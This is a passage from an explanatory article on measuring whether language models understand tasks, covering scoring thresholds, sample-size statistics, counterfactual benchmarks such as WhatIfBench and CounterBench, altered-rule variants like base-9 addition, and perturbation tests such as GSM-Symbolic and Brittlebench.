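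People who test understanding by ability don't have to prefer LOOK-UP, because a question about another planet would expose the limits of its table, just as it exposed the limits of Ana's memorized formula. The two sides would still disagree about systems that work differently inside but would answer every possible question the same way, and no exam can settle that disagreement.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart objects that the first condition requires a representation, and that behavior may not reveal whether an AI system has one. This is a fair objection to the wording, but in practice Barman and colleagues ask only for access to the relevant information, which may come from a database or the internet. Stuart also thinks that understanding takes skills that an agent deserves praise for having learned, and that current AI systems can't be responsible in the way this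 requires. On that view, a system could pass every test and still not understand. But a tester who wants to predict a system's answers can ignore whether it deserves praise, because that doesn't affect which questions it will get right.

### A pass mark for a whole subject

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define what it means to understand a whole subject, such as arithmetic. They start with the subject's *scope*, which is all the questions that belong to it, and how likely each one is to come up. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and they call an answer scoring 0 "ridiculous." An agent understands the subject if its average score over the scope reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very low limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

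"I don't know" is an acceptable answer to some questions. It would be ridiculous for 1 + 1, but it earns a high score when the question is whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

Their example of a ridiculous answer comes from ChatGPT in November 2023. The user said that event B took place during event A, and that event C began after A and ended before B did. The user then asked whether B or C began first, which the description leaves open. ChatGPT stated that A started first, then immediately gave the order as B, C, A.

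Whether a model passes can depend on how the marker scores mistakes. The scheduling assistant that always subtracts five hours is right in about 48 weeks of the year, or 92% of the time. If an answer that is one hour out earns half marks, the assistant averages 96% and never gives a ridiculous answer, so by this definition it understands the time difference. If such an answer earns nothing, because it makes someone miss the call, 8% of the assistant's answers are ridiculous and it fails.

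### How many questions are enough

Since nobody can ask every question in a large scope, a tester has to draw some at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number that is always sufficient for estimating an average score:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate misses by more than that margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, both are 0.05. The top of the fraction is then ln 40, or about 3.689, and the bottom is 0.005, so the tester needs 738 questions. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. The number of questions doesn't depend on the size of the scope, which can even be infinite.

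Ruling out rare failures takes a different calculation. A system that fails on more than 5% of questions has less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of answering n random questions without a failure, and 0.95ⁿ drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester who sees 59 correct answers in a row can therefore rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 correct answers in a row, because 0.999ⁿ falls much more slowly. A tester who allows one failure needs 93 questions instead of 59 to rule out a rate above 5%.

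Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest using about 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If a person marks the answers at $10 each, marking the longer test costs $100,000, and the developer has to pay again after retraining the model.

An explanation can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature, and the system supplies the exact procedure it uses to multiply. The tester can check the procedure, credit the system with the whole multiplication half, and sample only literature. Because literature is half of the scope, a 10-point error there shifts the overall average by only 5 points. A 10-point margin takes 185 questions, a quarter of the 738 needed for a 5-point margin. Ruling out an overall failure rate above 0.1% takes 1,497 literature questions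 instead of 2,995 questions from the whole scope.

The explanation has to be something a tester can apply without guesswork, such as a program, an equation or a table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also assume that the system used the procedure in its explanation and would apply it to every question the procedure covers. They call the second assumption more optimistic, but language models can also violate the first by giving explanations that don't match their answers.

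All these numbers assume that the tester draws each question independently and marks it correctly, that the system stays the same, and that questions come up in use with the same frequency as in the scope. A lookup table of two-digit sums would pass a test of 2,995 random two-digit sums, and the result would be correct for that scope, but the tester could not infer from it how the table would do in base 9.

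Including base 9 in the scope helps only if it comes up often enough. If 1% of the questions are in base 9 and a system gets all of them wrong, its accuracy can still be 99%. A random test of 59 questions has a 55% chance of including none of them. Testers who want to know how a system handles changed rules should therefore sample those questions separately.

### Marking open answers

The pendulum questions are easy to mark because physics determines the answers. Most what-if questions people ask outside a classroom have no agreed answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test called WhatIfBench from such questions. They collected 611 questions from sites such as Quora, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and the *xkcd* "What If?" pages, and kept 220. One asks what would have happened if American women had flown as combat pilots in the Second World War.

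The model writes a free-form answer, and another model, GPT-5.4, turns it into a graph by splitting the text into separate claims and drawing arrows between them, each labeled with a relation such as "cause," "result" or "contrast." GPT-5.4 then judges whether the answer's text supports each causal arrow. The share of causal arrows that are supported is the *process score*. GPT-5.4 also scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question, which produces the *rubric score*. The final score is the average of the two.

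Of six models, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.33%. A prompt that guided GPT-5.5 through causal reasoning raised its score to 67.25%.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors in answers that scored below 60. The most common for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Other errors included leaving a long chain of consequences unfinished, naming a consequence without explaining how it would come about, and reverting from the imagined situation to the real one. That last error appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

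The process score does not measure whether a causal claim is true. If an answer states that the oceans would freeze without the Moon because moonlight keeps them warm, the arrow earns full credit because both claims and the link between them are explicit. An answer that leaves out an obvious step loses credit, because GPT-5.4 is instructed not to fill in anything from outside knowledge.

The mistake about the Moon can lower only the rubric score. The instructions cap the average at 6 out of 10 for an answer with a major factual error. Such an answer could therefore get 100% for process and 60% for the rubric, for a final score of 80%, well above the best model's average.

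GPT-5.4, the judge, might also favor GPT-5.5 because both come from the same company. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 mark the answers again, the six models ranked in the same order, and their scores differed from GPT-5.4's by 0.63 points on average. The final scores also correlate well with human marks (0.83, compared with 0.94 between human markers). However, people who checked the graphs found about one arrow in ten invalid, so a model can lose points for a link that GPT-5.4 misread. These checks support the ranking of the models more than they support reading GPT-5.5's 64.62% as the share of what-if reasoning it gets right.

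### Questions with fixed answers

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) needs no judge because each question states all the rules. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions are about events with made-up names, so a model can't rely on what it has read about them. In one example, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, which causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Nothing else affects these events. The model must say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee.

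Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, and then Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, which makes the answer yes. Assuming that nothing further along the chain can happen without Nuv gives the wrong answer. Harder questions involve up to nine events, or add a common cause, like the air pressure that affects both the barometer and the storm. Two doctoral students who specialized in causal inference got 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

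Most models in the original study, including GPT-4o at 52.8%, scored around 50%, the level expected from guessing. When Wang and colleagues gave CounterBench to their six models in 2026, the scores ranged from 76.74% for Qwen3-Max to 85.71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 83.57%. Guessing still inflates these scores, since a model that could work out 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 85.7%. Even if each model answered all 1,200 questions, the margin of error on each score would be about 4 points by Hoeffding's inequality, more than the gap between the top two.

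DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench. One likely reason is that CounterBench states every dependence and tests whether a model can follow them, while in WhatIfBench the model must work out which dependences exist. Ana's mistake about the heavier planet could have come from a weakness in either ability. WhatIfBench scores also depend on knowledge and clear writing, and the benchmark's ranking of the six models closely follows their ranking on a general index of AI ability (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.37 for CounterBench). Six models are too few to tell how much of a WhatIfBench score comes from reasoning about alternatives and how much from general question-answering ability.

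## Changing the rules of a familiar task

In WhatIfBench and CounterBench, a model reads about an imagined situation and works out what would follow from it. Testers can also change one rule of a task that a model already does well and have the model do the new version. This new version, called a *counterfactual variant*, needs the same reasoning as the original but has different correct answers. Addition in base 9 is the simplest example.

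### What a wrong sum can reveal

Take 27 + 62, with both numbers in base 9. Seven and two make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Two and six make eight, the carried 1 makes nine, and one again writes 0 and carries 1. The total is 100. A tester can often tell from a wrong answer what went wrong:

| Answer | How someone could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Correct |
| 89 | Adding as in base 10 |
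| 90 | Carrying at nine in the right-hand column but not in the left |
| 81 | Converting to base 10 (25 + 56), adding, and forgetting to convert back |
| 80 | Forgetting the carried 1 |

The answer 89 shows a base-10 habit, and 90 suggests that the habit came back halfway through. Someone who answers 81 knows that the base matters, and 80 is a mistake that people also make in base 10.

Testers have to leave out the many sums that have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, because a correct answer doesn't show which base the model used. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases because neither column adds up to nine or more.

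### Eleven tasks in altered worlds

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to eleven tasks. It describes a task as a function that turns an input into an output in a "world", meaning the conditions under which someone does the task. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers and the world includes the number base. The sum of 27 and 62 is 89 in the base-10 world and 100 in the base-9 world. The *default world* is the set of conditions that apply in most examples of the task in ordinary text.

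Wu and colleagues changed the conditions w, which an ordinary test keeps fixed while varying the input x. If the task is equally hard under the usual and altered conditions, a model with a general procedure should score about the same under both. A much lower score under the altered conditions suggests that some of the model's usual success comes from a procedure that works only under the usual ones.

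A model might also fail because it never picked up the new rule. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer also depends on which rule applies. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10.

GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right for base 9. An early version of Claude got 47.5%, and Google's PaLM-2 got 53.5%. Half of the questions were about numbers ending in 0, which have the same successor in either base, so a model that counted in base 10 throughout would have scored 50%. Claude and PaLM-2 may therefore have missed the rule entirely. They got fewer than 1% of the base-9 sums right when asked to reason step by step, but we can learn little from this about how they add. GPT-4's result is more informative because the model mostly knew how to count in base 9 and still got only 38.6%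 of the sums right.

These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Numbers are in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a program prints | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | The same | 82.5 | 40.5 | none |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Verb comes before subject and object | 76.0 | 69.0 | 95.0 |
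| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | East and west swap places | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | The object is upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Two strings have different tunings | 42.5 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | The tune is in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
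| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two cards must share a number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 reasoned step by step in all of these tests except the program-writing one. For the two programming tasks, the scores cover only cases where the new rule changes the result.

The chess result shows that a model can lose its skill without consistently applying the old rules. Every opening in the test was legal under one starting position and illegal under the other. If GPT-4 had ignored the new starting position and judged as well as usual, it would have been right only about 12% of the time. Its actual accuracy of 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could also come from applying the old rules to some openings and the new rules to others.

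### What made the gap larger or smaller

GPT-4 did better when the altered rule was fairly common. When it answered without written steps, it got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use. It got only 38% right in base 11 and 23% in base 9, even though those bases are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best on "drop D," a popular alternative. PaLM-2 improved from 84% to 95% when north and south swapped places on the map. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training data included both arrangements, since some graphics software measures height upward from the bottom of the screen and some measures it downward from the top.

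Worked examples in the prompt helped too. One example raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 48.1%, four raised it to 79.7%, and sixteen raised it to 88.4%. In base 8, a single example was enough for 97.3%. The examples showed how to carry but did not contain the answers, so GPT-4 could add in base 9 much better than its first score suggested. (In bases 11 and 16, one example made it worse, and it took several more to help.)

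The gap between base 10 and base 16 widened with longer numbers. As the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues see the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized most of their sums whole. A procedure for base 10, like the one taught in school, would explain the pattern better.

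Wu and colleagues cautiously conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on narrower procedures, and that a model can use both on the same task. In most tasks, GPT-4 did better than chance under the altered rule, and it tended to do well on the altered versions of easier problems. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one.

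All four models date from the first half of 2023, and at least the arithmetic has since become much easier for models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, solved every number puzzle they were given, whatever the base. Small models still have trouble with altered rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, by reinforcement learning and then tested them under rules that contradicted what they had learned. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

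Stronger models can also fail when they must work out part of the situation before applying the change. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and prints 12 when the input is 5. To say what it would have printed for 9, a model must first infer that the hidden number is 7. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on coding questions that needed no such inference, but their scores fell to less than half on questions that did.

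### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

A low score on a variant does not show which step the model got wrong. Two groups of researchers who used letter puzzles disagreed about this in 2023 and 2024. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it appeared to have developed an ability to reason by analogy.

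GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet in its usual order many times, so in their *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tried puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar experiment in early 2024. Suppose *b* and *u* swap places, so that *b* comes after *t*. Moving the last letter of *q r s t* forward one place now gives *q r s b*, and a solver who answers *q r s u* is still using the ordinary alphabet. Both pairs found that GPT models did worse on such puzzles and argued that the earlier success depended on similarity to the training data.

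In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models had failed at counting. They argued that using an unfamiliar alphabet requires a model to find each letter's position in a list, which language models do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for. GPT-4 used code to look up the letters' positions and then did about as well as people. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two.

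The two conditions also differed in whether GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, which may explain some of the improvement. The results on ten of the puzzles do support their explanation, though. In these puzzles, GPT-4 had to continue a sequence by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the skip in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

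In November 2024, Lewis and Mitchell published a larger set of experiments in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They did not test models with code or written reasoning, so they did not settle whether those would close the gap. But two of their results suggest that counting cannot be the whole explanation.

In the comprehension check, models had to name the letter just before or after a given letter in the invented alphabet, and they were usually right. A puzzle in which one letter moves by one place requires no harder lookup than the check did. Yet on the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75% and GPT-4 scored 45%.

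The other result came from three-by-three grids of digits with one blank cell. In the original puzzles the blank is always at the bottom right, and GPT-4 scored 81% while people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random cell, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 had no trouble locating the blank, and replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its score. One possible reason for the drop is that when the blank comes last, the model only has to continue the text, which is what pre-training teaches it to do.

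The two sides of this dispute imply different things about what GPT-4 understood. If Webb and colleagues are right, it understood the puzzle's rule but could not carry out one of the steps. If Lewis and Mitchell are right, its understanding of the rule itself depended on familiar cases. The models in these experiments had no special training for reasoning, so neither conclusion necessarily applies to current models.

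### Planning with meaningless names

A third kind of variant keeps the rules and changes only the words for them. Blocksworld, a puzzle from early AI research, involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used it in 2023 to argue that language models cannot plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes their set of 600 problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also used a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which hides the meaning of words such as "stack." In a version from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the action "stack" becomes "act3" and the relation "on" becomes "pred7."

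A solver that works from the rules doesn't need these words, since the description states when each action is possible and what it changes. But early language models, which already did badly on the ordinary puzzles, failed almost completely on the disguised ones.

Recent models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The models could not use tools, and a program checked each plan. The updated results, which include a model from 2026, are:

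| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won part of a 2023 competition. It doesn't use the meanings of names, so its result is the same in both columns. GPT-4.1 solved no problems without the familiar words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer than with them and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu. The old conclusion that language models cannot plan no longer holds.

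The names still help somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when it had only random strings, and sometimes reached the limit on how much it could write. That limit may explain some of the 14 problems it lost.

In its written reasoning, the model also regularly recognized four of the eight kinds of disguised problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It could then have drawn on what it had read about them, but recognition does not explain its success, because its total fell by seven both on the four kinds it recognized (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never did (from 141 to 134).

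### When the comparison is unfair

A lower score on a variant is evidence that the model uses a narrow procedure only if the variant is about as hard as the original. The variant should also be rare in the training data and have one defensible answer. Few variants fully meet all three conditions, but a tester who knows which one is unmet can usually tell whether the result overstates or understates the model's understanding.

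#### Equal difficulty

If the changed version of a task is harder than the original, the gap in performance between them exaggerates how much the model depends on the usual rule. Compared with base 10, for example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol to keep track of. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

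The difficulty also depends on the solver's method. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes addition in base 8 as converting to base 10, adding, and converting back. A model that adds this way in base 9 makes three conversions, one for each number and one for the total. If it gets each conversion right 73% of the time and the addition right 98% of the time, it will get about 38% of the sums right (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.98). GPT-4's score is almost exactly that, so conversion errors could explain the whole gap.

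Wu and colleagues point out, in discussing tunes in unfamiliar keys, that relying on such a detour may itself be a sign that a model is too dependent on the usual conditions. That is a fair criticism of the model's procedure, but less clearly of its understanding, because a model that converts between bases has grasped how the answer depends on the base. Many people who understand base 9 well would do the sum the same way. A tester can find out which explanation is right by reading the wrong answers, as in the table for 27 + 62, or by testing conversion separately.

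Another solver's scores can also help show whether a change makes the task itself harder. Scorpion Maidu's total did not change when the names were random, so random names do not make a planning problem harder in itself, although a language model may still confuse them more easily. People's scores stayed steady on the simplest shuffled-alphabet puzzles, so these variants are not much harder for people.

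#### Rarity

If the variant is common in the training data, a model can pass it from memory, and the gap between its scores on the familiar task and the variant will be too small. Success on the variant is then weaker evidence that the model understands the task, though failure is still evidence that it doesn't. The results for base 8 and drop-D tuning probably have this flaw.

Variants also become more common in training data once researchers publish them. Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 whose training data extended past the publication of Hodel and West's puzzles, so they repeated their experiment with a new alphabet and got nearly the same result. Generating new names or alphabets for each test is a simple precaution, but it can fail if other text in the prompt reveals the original task. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, the description with the scrambled names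 opens with a comment containing the phrase "Blocks planning domain."

A model may also be able to translate a variant back into a version it remembers. Wu and colleagues give the example of a logic problem in which the tester replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises false. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and recall the original answer without reasoning about headphones. A change of number base doesn't allow such a simple substitution.

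#### A single right answer

If a puzzle has more than one reasonable answer, a "wrong" answer may come from good reasoning about a different rule. One of Webb and colleagues' shuffled alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h*. In one puzzle, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver must do the same to *h r q a j*. The intended rule is to put the letters in the shuffled alphabet's order, which gives *j r q a h*. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example and gives *h a q r j*.

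Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 fitted a valid alternative rule like this one. Counting them as correct would raise its score from 58% to 78%. People make such errors too, so the ambiguity affects comparisons between people and models less than it affects either score alone. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by stating the rule, but the puzzle then no longer tests whether the solver can discover it.

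### Holding the task fixed

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to meet these conditions in *MemoReason* by changing the facts in a document and keeping the reasoning the same. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, had compared real and invented facts but used different questions for each. Tighidet and colleagues argue that the difference in questions alone could explain the gap it found.

MemoReason uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. Every document also has ten fictitious versions, in which invented people, places, dates and numbers replace the originals. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a document mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up. Events also had to stay in the same order, and numbers had to stay near the originals to avoid implausible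 values, such as a lifespan of 800 years. An AI system drafted the material, and 15 people checked it, which took about 200 hours.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and had a new answer, with average drops of 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell by 7.8 points on these questions and from 95.7% to 92.3% on all questions. These drops are much smaller than GPT-4's in 2023, but the change was also milder because MemoReason replaces facts and keeps the rules of reasoning the same.

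The models seldom recited memorized facts. If a model had ignored the document and recalled the real fact, its wrong answer would match the answer for the original article, just as 89 matches the base-10 answer to 27 + 62. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on reasoning questions matched. Familiar names and facts seem to help models reason in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues could not identify.

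Other results narrow the possible explanations. If unfamiliar names simply made a document harder to read, models should also do worse on questions whose answers stay the same in the fictitious version. But only three of the nine models showed a clear drop on reasoning questions of that kind. More reasoning also did not remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 3.1 points when it reasoned briefly and 4.4 points when it reasoned at length, a difference that could be due to chance.

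Replacing only some of the facts often lowered scores more than replacing them all. Scores fell until about half of the names and numbers were new, then partly recovered. A document that places a real person in an invented company conflicts with what the model has learned, while a wholly invented document does so much less.

A model with a small gap can still make many errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, lost only 1.4 points, but it got 23% of the questions about fictitious documents wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more points but was still far more accurate, getting 7.7% of those questions wrong, up from 4.3% on the real articles. The error rate on fictitious documents is probably the better guide for someone who wants a model to answer questions about a company's internal records, because the model is unlikely to have seen those records in training.

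## Changing the details of a problem

Tighidet and colleagues replaced many of a document's facts at once. Testers can also make a much smaller edit to a single problem, such as a typo, a new name or one extra remark. Researchers call this a *perturbation*. The model's answer should change if the edit changes the correct answer, and stay the same otherwise.

### Small kiwis and eaten kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave language models a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The models had to work out how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

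Subtracting would have been right if Oliver had eaten five of the kiwis. Two crude habits show why a test needs both remarks:

| Remark about Sunday's kiwis | Correct total | Model that always subtracts | Model that ignores all remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five were smaller than average | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| Oliver ate five | 185 | 185 | 190 |

A model that ignores every added remark would get a perfect score on a test where all the added remarks are irrelevant, but it would understand the problem no better than a model that always subtracts.

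A model can also miss a change because the edited problem looks like a familiar one. Suppose ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three are sitting side by side is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible trios are side by side. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed the problem so that the first speaker must be sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore speak second, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so the chance falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

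### How the method developed

In 2020, two groups of researchers turned this idea into general methods for testing language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its *invariance tests* use edits that should not affect the output, and its *directional expectation tests* use edits that should affect it in a known way. One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. If a tester changes a person's name in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If the tester changes it in only one, the questions are about different people and no longer ask the same thing. BERT, which was right 91% of the time on the ordinary test, failed 12% of the cases with both names changed and 35% of the cases with one name changed.

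Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test items. The edits usually changed the correct answer. An item's edited versions form its *contrast set*, and a model is *consistent* on an item if it gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency is a stricter measure than average accuracy. For example, if each true-or-false item had one edited version with the opposite answer, a model that answered both versions the same way would be right half the time but never consistent.

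One experiment tested a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders," the phrase starting with "with" describes "talks." In "They demanded talks with great urgency," it describes "demanded." The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar, but it got both versions right for only 17.3% of such pairs. It usually made the same choice whatever came after "with."

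Mirzadeh and colleagues automated the editing by turning 100 grade-school math problems into templates and filling each with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave them 50 test sets. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the published ones, perhaps because the published problems had leaked into their training data. New numbers had more effect than new names. Adding irrelevant remarks like the one about small kiwis lowered scores far more, and the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the remark, generally didn't help.

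Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. Both rewrites changed the answer, but only the "hard" one made the original method of solution fail. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Original | Same method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
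| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The hard rewrites also need more advanced mathematics, so the drop in the last column doesn't by itself show that the models were solving the familiar problem instead. The mistakes are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and blamed a memorized method or condition for fewer than half of them (40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's).

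### When a changed answer is only chance

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a changed answer after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right, and each attempt is independent of the others. A tester gives it 100 questions, then gives it the same 100 again without changing a word. On average, the results are:

| | Right the second time | Wrong the second time |
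|---|---|---|
| **Right the first time** | 81 | 9 |
| **Wrong the first time** | 9 | 1 |

Nine answers change from right to wrong between the two runs. If the tester had changed the names for the second run and counted only those nine answers, the new names would have seemed to cause errors on 9% of problems.

Counting the answers that flip from wrong to right exposes the mistake, because chance produces equal numbers of flips in each direction on average. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the questions whose outcome changed and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 18 answers out of 200 go from right to wrong and 18 go from wrong to right, there is no sign that the edit did harm. If 30 go from right to wrong and only 6 go the other way, the edit almost certainly did harm, since coin tosses would split that unevenly less than once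 in 10,000 times.

The tester should also run the original questions more than once, because the amount of chance flipping varies between models. A model that is always right on 80 questions and has a 50% chance on the other 20 also averages 90%, but only 5 of its answers would flip from right to wrong. Repeating the originals can also reveal an effect when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose an edit makes some problems easier for the model and others harder, so that 15 answers in 100 flip each way and accuracy stays the same. If only 5 flip each way when the wording is unchanged, the model is sensitive to the edit.

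Chance could also explain why one model's best and worst scores on the 50 test sets in GSM-Symbolic were more than 12 points apart, a gap the paper highlights. If a model had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 16 points. The gap would be smaller if some questions were much easier for the model than others. The spread is therefore weak evidence of fragile reasoning, but a 65% drop after an irrelevant remark is added to the problems is far too large to be due to chance.

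Even a real drop in accuracy can mean different things. Say a model always solves each of 100 problems, and its average falls to 90% after the problems are edited. It may now always fail on 10 of them, in which case something in those 10 edits misleads it, and reading them may show what. Or it may now solve each problem nine times out of ten, which would mean the edits have made it slightly less reliable on every problem. Running each problem once gives about 90% in both cases, but running each one ten times would show which has happened.

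### Do newer models still fail?

Four studies from 2026 tested edits that preserve the answer, and one also tested edits that change the correct response. One of the four used small models from 2023 and 2024, and the other three used more recent models.

#### Typos and stray characters

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied small edits to eight common benchmarks. They tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Human and AI judges checked samples of the edited questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Here are the drops for four of the models on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

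| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop for the most harmful edit in its group, averaged over the benchmarks. Picking the worst of several results exaggerates the effect, because one of them will usually be low by chance. That could explain many of the drops of a point or two, but probably not drops of six to nine points across six benchmarks. The two commercial models were much less sensitive than the small Llama model to stray characters, but about as sensitive to typos and missing words.

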